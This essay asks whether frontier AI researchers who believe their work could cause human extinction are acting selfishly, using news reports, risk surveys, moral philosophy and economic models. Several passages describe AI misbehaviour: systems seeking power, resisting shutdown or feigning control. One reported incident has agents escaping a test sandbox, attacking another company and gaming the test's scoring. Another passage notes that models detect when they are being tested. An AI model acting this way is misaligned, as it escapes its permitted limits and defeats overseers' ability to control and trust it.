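# Is it selfish for AI researchers to build systems they believe could cause catastrophe?

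## Researchers who build what they say could kill everyone

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and explained why in a post on X. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints the post in full. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work.) He also claimed that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He then addressed the question of why they are still building it if they believe that. Some people suspect the answer is selfishness.

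Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI systems. Their staff do capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, and safety research, which aims to make systems do what people intend and to limit harm when they do not. Frontier work is research and engineering that makes the most capable systems more capable, or that a lab needs to train and release them. It therefore includes some safety research.

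Coxon worked on capabilities, specifically on pretraining, the computationally heavy stage in which a model learns to predict an enormous quantity of text and other data. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude get their base knowledge at this stage, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Better pretraining makes the next model more capable, more or less by definition.

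Coxon gave up shares by leaving Anthropic early. Labs pay their staff partly in shares that vest, which means that employees own them only after working for a set period and forfeit them if they leave sooner. In an interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon said that Anthropic's period was six months and that he had left after four. Anthropic went public in November, and most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). He kept the shares he had earned at OpenAI. At Stanford University on 9 November, he called them "blood money" and explained why he still had them: "I like money, bro". People on social media ridiculed him, and a few days later he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

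Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He had moved there because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of his interview with the Wall Street Journal. He objected to the race. He thinks a company under pressure to race will end up cutting corners, and that a private company should not be launching a gamble of this kind at all. His account is therefore evidence of what his colleagues believe rather than of misconduct at Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check what those colleagues told him in private.

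Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger as adding that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for ...". He also said the company was not clearly on track to find one. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned.

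Hubinger stayed, though he and Coxon seem to hold much the same view of the danger, so that view alone cannot explain why Coxon left. Coxon made models more capable, while Hubinger's job is to make them safe, and a critic could reasonably blame only one of them.

### How AI could do this much harm

The core worry is that AI smarter than humans "could escape our control and destroy us", as an explainer on NDTV puts it. Engineers train a modern AI system by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the training may leave it with a goal that resembles the intended one but departs from it in untested situations. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, lists the usual versions of this worry, taken from an overview by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. A system might push a flawed objective to an extreme.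 Its goals might drift as its environment changes, or it might seek power, which is useful for almost any goal. It might also appear to be under control when it is not. If such a system were more capable than its overseers and had access to computers, money and laboratories, it could resist a shutdown and take resources that people need to live.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to trick it. This is decent evidence that AI systems will use unauthorised means to reach a goal, but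 much weaker evidence that they could defeat humanity. Coxon also says that current models recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave outside it.

People who want to cause mass death but lack the skill could misuse even an obedient AI system, for instance by having it help them create a deadly pathogen. Kauk's list also includes accidents and thefts at the labs, and competition that drives armies or companies to hand control to unsafe systems.

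The third danger is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better successor with less and less human work. This would leave less time to deal with the other dangers, though it would kill nobody by itself. Coxon told AFP, in an interview carried by The Standard, that decades of AI research might fit into months and that highly dangerous systems could exist by the end of 2027. The prospect worries people who run frontier research as well as those who have left it. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with a group that included the academic pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

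### How likely they think it is

Extinction risk is the probability that AI leads to the death of all humans. Insiders' estimates of it are hard to compare because they often don't give a time period and sometimes describe a different event. Two of the estimates below come from video interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research collected and The Jerusalem Post covered in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

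| Who | Estimate | Of what | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | Things going "really, really badly" | None given | NDTV, September 2026 (original date not given) |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | AI killing all humans | Next ten years | Stanciuc, September 2026 |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | None given | The Jerusalem Post, September 2026 |
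| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction | None given | SMARTmania, on the September 2026 interviews |

Only Hubinger's figure can be converted into a yearly risk. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1.05% a year, compounded. Amodei's range may well include disasters that some people survive, so it is unclear whether he is more or less worried than Hubinger. Irving's coin-toss estimate is five times Nanda's minimum, though both men have worked at DeepMind. Some people give no number. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

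Palisade found these interviewees through its own contacts, so they are not a random sample of lab staff, and it concedes that safety teams are overrepresented. Nanda says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduces the risk. A pretraining researcher who thinks the danger is tiny has little reason to appear in such a video. Still, company leaders have also expressed concern. In 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all backed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

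The best evidence for the wider field is a survey that the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round, which was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. Roughly one in ten responded, 2,052 people in all, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. On the general question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%. The median had been 5% in the 2023 round (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Across three wordings of the question in the latest round, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or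 more.

I would not lean on the exact numbers.

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts approached did not reply, and those who did may be more or less worried than the rest. The question covers permanent disempowerment as well as death. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few people from the frontier labs, which publish less than they used to. The answers also predate 2026.

Researchers disagree widely about the size of the risk. According to the quartiles in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of respondents to the same survey put it at 1% or less. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of answers in the 2023 round ranged from 0% to 70%. Answers also varied widely when the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk before 2050. Three mathematics professors said 60–80%, others called the risk low and the evidence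 very weak, and a third group thought nobody knows enough to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

The question of selfishness, as posed here, concerns only researchers who take the risk seriously and carry on. Those who put the risk near zero may be wrong, even carelessly wrong, but they don't believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

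Researchers can take the risk seriously without wanting a slowdown. AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. But 51% put the risk at 10% or more. If the people who answered each question are typical of the whole sample, at least 17% of researchers see a risk of that size and still did not choose a slower pace.

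### Selfish, wrong or hypocritical

Critics often complain together that lab researchers do this work for the money, that they have no right to do it, and that they don't act in line with what they say. Any one of these complaints could be true while the other two are false.

The complaint about money is about motive. Selfish people give their own interests more weight relative to other people's than they are entitled to, and those interests include status, enjoyment and survival as well as pay. To support this charge, a critic needs evidence about how the researcher makes decisions, such as whether she would still do the work on a university salary, or would accept the same gamble if a stranger would get the rewards. A large salary is a good reason to ask these questions, but it is not enough to answer them.

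The complaint that researchers have no right to do the work is about the act, so it can hold even against someone with spotless motives. A researcher could give away her pay and join a lab purely out of concern for humanity, and her work could still raise the chance that everyone dies. Whether she has a right to do it depends on how much risk the work adds, what would happen without her, and whether the people exposed to the risk have any say. Conversely, a man who takes a safety job only for the shares may be selfish and still do the world some good.

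People are hypocrites when what they profess doesn't match what they believe or do. A lab employee would be a hypocrite if he warned of extinction in public but privately thought it nonsense, which is what people suspect when they dismiss the warnings as marketing. He would also be a hypocrite if he demanded that everyone else stop but had no reason to exempt himself. Hubinger's reply to Coxon fits neither description. He said that the danger is real and that his own employer has no plan for it, which he would be unlikely to say just for show.

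Stanciuc describes the situation as "not hypocrisy but a trap", in which everyone believes in the danger and nobody thinks they can stop alone. Irving disputes part of that, telling Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much this is purely a coordination problem, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". Even if Stanciuc is right, he has answered only the charge of hypocrisy. A researcher may still have taken the job for the money, and may still be wrong to stay in it.

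In Coxon's case, the charges do not support one another. He gave up his Anthropic shares, which is some evidence that money did not drive his decision to leave. He kept OpenAI shares that he himself called blood money, which looked hypocritical, and people laughed at him for it. Neither fact bears on whether his three years of pretraining research were wrong. Giving away the proceeds would not undo wrongful research, and if the research was not wrong, the shares were ordinary pay that he had no special reason to give up.

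## What makes a choice selfish

Selfishness means giving oneself more weight than one is entitled to, so a choice made for one's own benefit is selfish only if somebody else gets less than their due. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002), one soldier throws himself on a grenade to save the others, and another pushes a comrade onto it to save himself. The second soldier is selfish because he sacrifices his comrade, not because he wants to live. A third soldier who dived behind a wall would also want to live, but nobody would call him selfish if he left the others no worse off.

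Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century Anglican bishop, also found the fault in too little concern for others. In his *Preface to the Sermons* (1969 edition), he denied that people care too much about their own good and thought that, if anything, they care too little about it. He lamented "that they have so little regard for the good of others".

To make the definition more exact, suppose a choice brings a woman a gain of 10 and causes other people a loss of 50, on a common scale, and suppose she may fairly count her own interests three times as heavily as a stranger's. Her gain then counts for 30, less than the loss of 50, so she should decline. If she goes ahead because she actually counts her interests ten times as heavily, her choice is selfish. In general, for a gain G, a loss to others L, a fair weight f and an actual weight a, the choice is selfish when fG < L < aG. If the loss to others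 were only 20, she could fairly go ahead, and her choice would not be selfish even if she counted her interests ten times as heavily. The threefold weight is a placeholder, since philosophers disagree about how much extra weight people may give themselves.

Ethical egoists hold that people morally ought to do whatever best serves their own interests, which would make it impossible to give oneself too much weight. Kraut (1998), in *Egoism and altruism*, objects that no fact about oneself justifies disregarding everyone else. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Ethical Egoism* (2020) compares the view to racism and sexism, as a prejudice in favour of oneself. Egoists can reply that they have good reason to treat others decently because they need other people's cooperation. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that reason doesn't apply when the others can neither help nor retaliate,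 and most people think one should still pull a drowning stranger out of the water if it only means getting a sleeve wet.

People can confuse selfishness with self-interest, enjoyment or ambition. Most self-interested choices, such as going to the dentist or asking for a raise, wrong nobody. People can enjoy any kind of action, including helping others. Ambition is usually self-interested, because status and success benefit the person who has them, but it becomes selfish only when that person takes too much from others to get them, for instance by claiming a colleague's work.

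Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk of harm, and people can do that for someone else's sake. A father who runs red lights to get his daughter to an exam is reckless with pedestrians' lives but gains little. A man who keeps an inheritance he was meant to share is selfish, though he puts nobody in danger. So a critic who shows that AI researchers are knowingly taking unjustified risks with other people's lives has a case that they are reckless, but still needs separate evidence that they are selfish.

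### The theory that everyone is selfish

Psychological egoism is the theory that people only ever pursue their own interest as an end in itself, and help others only as a means to it. If it were true, AI researchers would be selfish, but so would everyone else. The charge would apply to Coxon for leaving Anthropic as much as to Hubinger for staying, so it would no longer distinguish anyone from anyone else. The theory is popular in conversation, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, most philosophers explicitly reject it, and scholars attribute it mainly to Thomas Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham.

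Some argue that every choice is selfish because people always act on their own motives. Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, replies that this premise is true by definition and so can't establish anything about what people want. Every motive belongs to the person who has it, but whether it is selfish depends on its aim. Butler made a similar point earlier, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*. He argued that if we call every motive self-love, we lose the words to distinguish a man who coolly calculates his own advantage from one who ruins himself for a friend or for revenge.

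A better argument appeals to pleasure. People generally feel pleased when they get what they want, so perhaps the pleasure is what they wanted all along. Feinberg doubts the premise, since people often feel flat or bitter after getting what they wanted. He also denies that the conclusion follows. In an example he borrows from the psychologist William James, an ocean liner burns coal across the Atlantic, but burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage.

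Butler argued that the pleasure of satisfying a desire depends on first wanting something other than pleasure. We enjoy eating food, but not swallowing stones, because we have an appetite for food. Feinberg applies this to a possibly apocryphal story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln told a fellow coach passenger that all men do good out of selfishness, then stopped the coach to lift some drowning piglets out of a swamp. When asked where the selfishness came in, he said he had done it for his own peace of mind. But leaving the piglets to drown would have disturbed him only if he already cared about them, so he wanted something besides his own peace of mind.

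This refutes the claim that people want only pleasure, but not quite every form of egoism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the egoist's best answer, which is that the desire that comes before the pleasure may still be about oneself. Someone who enjoys helping might want to be the one who helps because it makes her feel powerful, and Lincoln might have wanted to be a rescuer.

Experiments are more useful here than further argument. The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues found that people who feel more empathy help more, then tested selfish explanations for this one at a time. If people help to end their own distress, they should help less when they can end it more easily by leaving the room, but high-empathy subjects did not. They also helped no less when they believed nobody would find out what they did, which counts against fear of disapproval as the explanation.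 Their mood depended on whether the person still needed help rather than on whether they had provided it themselves, which bears directly on the egoist's reply to Butler. Critics can question details such as whether subjects believed that leaving would end their distress, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that all helping is selfish.

The cynic can say that people hide their selfish motives even from themselves. Feinberg grants that this involves no logical mistake and is sometimes true. He objects that a claim about all human action needs a great deal of evidence, which egoists have not supplied.

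A weaker theory, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka called predominant egoism, is easier to defend. It holds that people rarely act unselfishly, and do so mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others is large, or when the beneficiaries are friends, family or favourite causes. If that is right, it is reasonable to suspect that someone with millions of dollars in unvested shares is influenced by them. But this is only a suspicion about any particular person, and preventing an AI catastrophe is a favourite cause for many people at the labs, so even on this theory they may be acting unselfishly.

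### A surgeon who loves operating

A surgeon might look forward to every operation and be bored on holiday. Her patients would probably be glad that she enjoys her work. By Butler's argument, her enjoyment shows that she cares about something in the work, but not that she operates for the enjoyment.

It also leaves open what the surgeon cares about. She may want her patients to recover, or she may love operating itself. Usually both motives lead to the same choice, because a well-performed operation is good for the patient. They can lead to different choices when a patient would do equally well on tablets. If she prescribes the tablets, her love of operating has done no harm, but if she persuades herself that he needs surgery, she is putting that love ahead of his interests.

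The same reasoning applies to a researcher who loves building AI models. Her enjoyment of the work doesn't show that she does it for the enjoyment. Feinberg imagines a man called Jones who has no curiosity and no interest in art, sport or other people, and wants only to be happy. Jones will fail, because he cares about nothing that could make him happy. A researcher who is thrilled when a training run works must be unlike Jones, since she wouldn't be thrilled unless she cared about the problem.

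But her enthusiasm is less reassuring than the surgeon's. Being good at surgery largely means doing patients good. A capabilities researcher's skill is in making models more capable, and if she thinks capable models might kill everyone, she can't assume that doing her job well is good for the public. Her equivalent of the patient who only needs tablets is a fascinating idea that she believes would be dangerous to pursue, and we can judge her far better by whether she drops it than by how much she enjoys her job.

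### The pull of discovery

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, described how hard it is to drop a technically appealing idea. He was speaking in 1954 at a closed US Atomic Energy Commission hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) quotes him: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He added that people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success.

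This comes from testimony that was mainly about the hydrogen bomb, though writers often quote it as a confession about the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The full testimony is in the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*. Oppenheimer had opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb in 1949, when the available design was poor. By 1951 physicists had a much better design, and he testified that it was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". He mentioned the atomic bomb as an earlier example.

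Oppenheimer described scientists building first and considering the consequences afterwards, when it may be too late to decide against building. His remark doesn't mention money or fame. Scientists who work in this order fail to weigh other people's interests, and they can do so without any thought of personal gain.

Geoffrey Hinton echoed him in 2015. Hinton had spent decades developing deep learning, the approach behind today's AI systems, and was working for Google. According to The New Yorker, when he came to speak at the Royal Society in London, he talked with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligence. Hinton said he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could offer the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

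Hinton's answer is remarkably frank, but it is weaker evidence about today's researchers than it seems. He was worried about governments misusing AI, and he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. He also doubted that people could control a more intelligent system, which he compared to a child controlling its parents, but he did not say he expected his own work to kill everyone within a decade. The exchange does show that a leading researcher could believe his field would do serious harm, know the standard justifications for continuing, and admit that they were not his reason.

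Butler would have said that this reason, curiosity, is no more self-interested than kindness. He distinguished self-love, the general desire for one's own happiness, from "particular affections", which are desires for specific things outside oneself. The glossary to a modernised edition, *Five Sermons* (2010), includes being drawn to something by curiosity among these affections, and Butler himself put "love of arts" on the same footing as benevolence and revenge. A curious person can want to know how something works without seeking her own happiness.

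An egoist could answer that knowledge is good for the person who has it. On some accounts of self-interest, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls objective, knowledge is part of a person's good whether or not she wants it, so curiosity might be self-interested.

I think whether curiosity is selfish depends on what the curious person wants. Suppose a researcher has spent two years on a problem and a rival lab publishes the solution. If she is delighted, she wanted the answer, but if she is crushed, she at least partly wanted to be the one who found it, which is a wish about herself. Many scientists would feel some of both. Hinton's phrase "the prospect of discovery" could describe either motive.

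Even the wish to be first is selfish only when someone does too much harm to others in pursuing it. Unselfish motives can also lead people to behave badly. Feinberg points out that malice is often unselfish, since people will ruin themselves to hurt an enemy. A scientist who would risk everybody's life, including her own, purely out of love of knowledge would not be selfish in the ordinary sense, but she would still be treating other people's lives as worth less than the answer to her question.

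### Two tests and three researchers

Two tests help separate these cases. The motive test is whether the person would still do the work if it stopped benefiting her. The weighing test is whether she gave due weight to other people's interests when she decided to do it.

The motive test is easy to misuse, because failing it shows only that personal benefit keeps someone in a job, which is true of most people who work. Most nurses would leave if the hospital stopped paying them, and that does not make them selfish. A person is selfish only if they also fail the weighing test by giving their own interests too much weight.

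Three hypothetical researchers at the same frontier lab all accept Hubinger's estimate that AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years.

Mona works at an AI company for the money. She builds tests that detect dangerous behaviour in models before release, and she would leave for a bank if it paid better. Last year the pretraining team offered her 50% more pay, but she turned the offer down because she thought the work would put other people in too much danger. She fails the motive test because she works for the money, but passes the weighing test because she put other people's safety ahead of higher pay.

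Piet does pretraining research because he wants to solve the problem. He would happily do it on a university salary, with no shares and someone else's name on the results. It is harder to test whether he would do it without the enjoyment, because the enjoyment comes from caring about the problem, and he would probably have to stop caring to stop enjoying it. A fairer test is to offer him the enjoyment without the discovery, say through a drug that would make him feel he had solved the problem. He would refuse it, so he passes the motive test. But he fails the weighing test badly, because he knows his work makes dangerous systems more likely and has never let that affect what he works on. Since he also ignores the risk to himself and doesn't need the discovery to be his, "reckless" describes him better than "selfish".

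**Dana** passes both tests. She works at an AI lab to prevent disaster, though she took a pay cut to join and dislikes the job. She would benefit from surviving, but she would do the same work if she expected the danger to arrive only after her own death. She believes the world will be safer if her lab stays ahead of less careful ones, so she works on making its models more capable. She has tried to count everyone's interests fairly and has given her own no more weight than a stranger's.

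| Researcher | Would do the work without the personal benefit? | Gave others' interests their due? | Selfish choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mona (money) | No | Yes | No |
| Piet (puzzle) | Yes | No | No, but reckless |
| Dana (disaster) | Yes | Yes | No |

The tests give conflicting results for Mona and Piet, and a critic who looked only at motives would blame the wrong one. Dana may be acting wrongly too. If she is mistaken about the race, her work makes the catastrophe she fears more likely, despite her good intentions.

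With one detail of her story changed, Mona's choice is clearly selfish and she fails both tests. She accepts the pretraining job for the extra pay, believing that the danger to others outweighs any fair claim she has to the money. If a stranger were getting the pay, she would say that nobody should do the work.

Or suppose she would have accepted the offer, but the pretraining team never made it. Mona is then a selfish person who builds useful safety tests. Her work is permissible, and the public has no reason to want her to stop, though it should worry about what she will do when a better offer comes.

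Real researchers are harder to test because outsiders rarely learn what they would have done in other circumstances. Coxon's decision to give up his Anthropic shares is weak evidence of why he did pretraining research for three years. Neel Nanda has said he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work reduced the risk, but that concerns the purpose of his work. The motive test requires knowing whether he would stay on a much smaller salary. Both men are also reporting their own motives, which people often misjudge. For the weighing test, the most useful evidence would be the projects and job offers that researchers turned down because of the danger to other people, but labs and their staff seldom publish this information.

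## What the researcher gains and what everyone else risks

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of roughly 4,000, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts that at about 34 times what major technology companies typically paid before going public, and more than seven times what Google paid in 2003. Stock pay equaled 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies.

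The average covers everyone at OpenAI, including people who do no research, and a few very large packages could pull it well above what a typical employee gets. Shares are also worth only what buyers will pay. Still, according to Fortune, if OpenAI went public near its reported valuation of $830 billion, thousands of its employees could become multimillionaires. Anthropic was preparing to go public in a listing that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*. At that price, an employee who owned a millionth of the company would have $2 million.

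Fortune reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has no equity in it and earns a salary of $76,000, so he probably doesn't stay for the pay. Frontier work also brings status, influence over an important technology, and problems that many researchers find fascinating.

Researchers may also hope for cures and longer lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) imagines a superintelligence that could regrow the neurons Alzheimer's patients have lost and restore old people to youthful health. A researcher whose father has Alzheimer's has a strong personal reason to want this soon. But strangers with Alzheimer's would benefit too, whereas her company shares benefit only her and anyone she chooses to give them to.

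No published survey seems to have asked frontier researchers why they do the work, so claims about their motives rest mostly on impressions. David Krueger, a computer scientist who favours restricting the supply of AI chips, shared his with a Canadian parliamentary committee (testimony on openparliament.ca). He mentioned the belief that somebody else will build the technology anyway, the desire "to make tons of money", and, for some, the wish to see AI replace humanity as the next step in evolution. He did not say how common each motive is.

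### Dying along with everyone else

A researcher whose work could cause human extinction bears only about one part in eight billion of the expected harm herself. That share is too small to support the argument, made by some people, that her work can't be selfish because she and her children would die too, and nobody would trade their own life for a salary.

Suppose a researcher's work adds 1 in 10 million to the probability of extinction. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), uses about $10 million as a typical value for the life of a 40-year-old American. Economists estimate such values from what people will pay, or accept, for small changes in their risk of death. The expected cost to the researcher is $10 million divided by 10 million, or $1. At the same value per life, the expected cost to all 8 billion people is $8 billion, which corresponds to 800 expected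 deaths.

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much risk one person's work adds, and estimates of the value of a life vary widely between countries and methods. But if everyone's life has the same value, the researcher's share of the expected cost is one in eight billion, whatever the added risk. If she valued her own life at $1 billion, her expected cost would still be $100. If she cared about her husband and two children as much as herself, and valued each life at $10 million, it would be $4.

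So self-interest barely restrains her. If she earns an extra $1 million, the job remains a good deal for her until her own work adds about ten percentage points to the risk of extinction. (People usually demand more than proportional compensation for large risks, so the true limit is probably lower, but it is still nowhere near 1 in 10 million.)

She may still be frightened. If she puts the total risk at 10%, her expected loss from everyone's work combined is $1 million, and she would have good selfish reasons to want the whole industry to stop. But resigning would remove only her own contribution. She would save herself $1 of expected harm and give up her pay, so her fear can be sincere without changing where she works.

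Drunk driving is inconsiderate even though drunk drivers also risk their own lives. The researcher's position is more lopsided than theirs, because she and a stranger in Peru each bear $1 of expected harm from her work, but only she gets the $1 million.

In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of launching artificial general intelligence (AGI) against the other dangers people face while they wait. He concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. A 75-year-old who wants to live to see the cures AGI might bring can't wait decades for a safer launch, but humanity can, provided nothing else wipes it out in the meantime.

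### How heavily people may count themselves

Most people think they may favour themselves to some degree. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler made this idea precise in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He was responding to the view that people must always do whatever has the best results overall, which leaves them little room for lives of their own. His "agent-centred prerogative" lets people multiply their own interests by some factor M before comparing them with other people's. They may then choose something worse overall, as long as the loss to others is no more than M times their own gain. M corresponds to the fair weight f in the earlier formula for selfishness, and Scheffler did not give it a number.

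In the example above, the researcher gains $1 million, or $1,250 for every expected death, and the expected loss to others is $8 billion, so the prerogative permits her work only if M is at least 8,000.

| Added extinction risk (illustrative) | Expected cost to her | Expected cost to everyone | Expected deaths | M needed to justify a $1 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $0.01 | $80 million | 8 | 80 |
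| 1 in 10 million | $1 | $8 billion | 800 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $800 billion | 80,000 | 800,000 |

Even at a value of $100,000 per life, a hundredth of Jones's figure, she would need an M of 80 in the middle row.

She could defend an M of 8,000, monstrous as it sounds, by pointing out that ordinary people seem to rely on large values too. Suppose a man could save a stranger's life by giving up $10,000, and we think it's acceptable for him to keep the money. If the stranger's life is worth $10 million, we are allowing him an M of at least 1,000.

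Shelly Kagan turned this point against Scheffler in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984). The prerogative depends only on the sizes of the gain and the loss, not on whether the agent causes the loss or merely fails to prevent it. So if M is large enough to let a man keep $10,000 rather than save a life, it is also large enough to let him kill someone for $10,000, as in Kagan's example of a man who kills his rich uncle for the inheritance. Almost everyone considers the killing murder but thinks keeping the money is permissible, or at least forgivable.

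I think Kagan's objection also defeats the researcher's defence. Her work adds to the danger, so she can't claim the leniency we show people who don't donate. A prerogative large enough to cover her work would also let people kill strangers for $1,250 each. Defenders of the prerogative can avoid Kagan's conclusion by adding a separate rule against harming people, but that rule might forbid her work however much she gained from it.

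On these numbers, someone who does frontier work only for an extra $1 million weighs her own interests at least 8,000 times as heavily as a stranger's. That is selfish on any plausible view of how far she may fairly favor herself. But this conclusion holds only if she accepts the numbers and her work does no good for anyone else.

### Growth against extinction

Many researchers would reject the second assumption. They think AI, if it goes well, will make nearly everyone richer and healthier, in which case the public gets something in return for the risk. Jones built two models of how much extinction risk a society should accept for such benefits.

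In Jones's first model, society chooses how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. Each year of use makes consumption grow at a rate g and carries a risk δ of killing everyone, so consumption per person rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT) while the probability of survival falls to e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, that survivors then consume the same amount forever, and that death counts as zero wellbeing.

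Another year of AI is worth having as long as the growth it brings is worth more than the lives it endangers. Jones measures the value of a year of life, v, in years of average consumption. A year of life in the US is valued at around $250,000 and average annual consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. Society should stop using AI when v equals g/δ, where g is the growth rate with AI and δ is the annual existential risk from it.

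Jones assumes 10% growth a year, about five times the American average over the past 150 years. If the risk is 1% a year, g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which γ measures. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has taken a 4% risk of extinction.

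If the risk is 2% a year instead, g/δ is only 5. The value of life is already higher than that, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk figures. Insiders' estimates of extinction risk differ by much more than a factor of two, so they could lead to opposite decisions even among people who agree about everything else.

The results also change drastically with γ because at γ = 2 there is a limit to how good money can make a life. If we set today's consumption at 1, wellbeing at consumption c is 7 − 1/c in Jones's model. People have 6 units of wellbeing today and no amount of money can get them above 7, so they would be risking 6 units to gain at most 1.

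Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk. Society can either adopt AI, which kills everyone with probability δ, or continue without it, with 2% growth and a death rate of 1% a year. If U₀ is total welfare without AI and U₁ is total welfare with successful AI, adopting it is worthwhile when δ is below 1 − U₀/U₁. Jones calculates this cut-off for 10% growth and for a "singularity" that makes everyone infinitely rich immediately. He also considers the case where AI halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

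| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Going from 6 units of wellbeing to 7 would be worth a one-in-seven risk if people would otherwise stay at 6 forever. But ordinary growth would make them richer anyway, and with Jones's other assumptions this halves the acceptable risk to one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

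Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. If γ is 2 or 3, which Jones finds more plausible than 1, no amount of wealth would justify a 10% risk, but halving the death rate would. The limit on the value of money doesn't apply to longer life, because longer life is measured in the same units as the risk, years of life.

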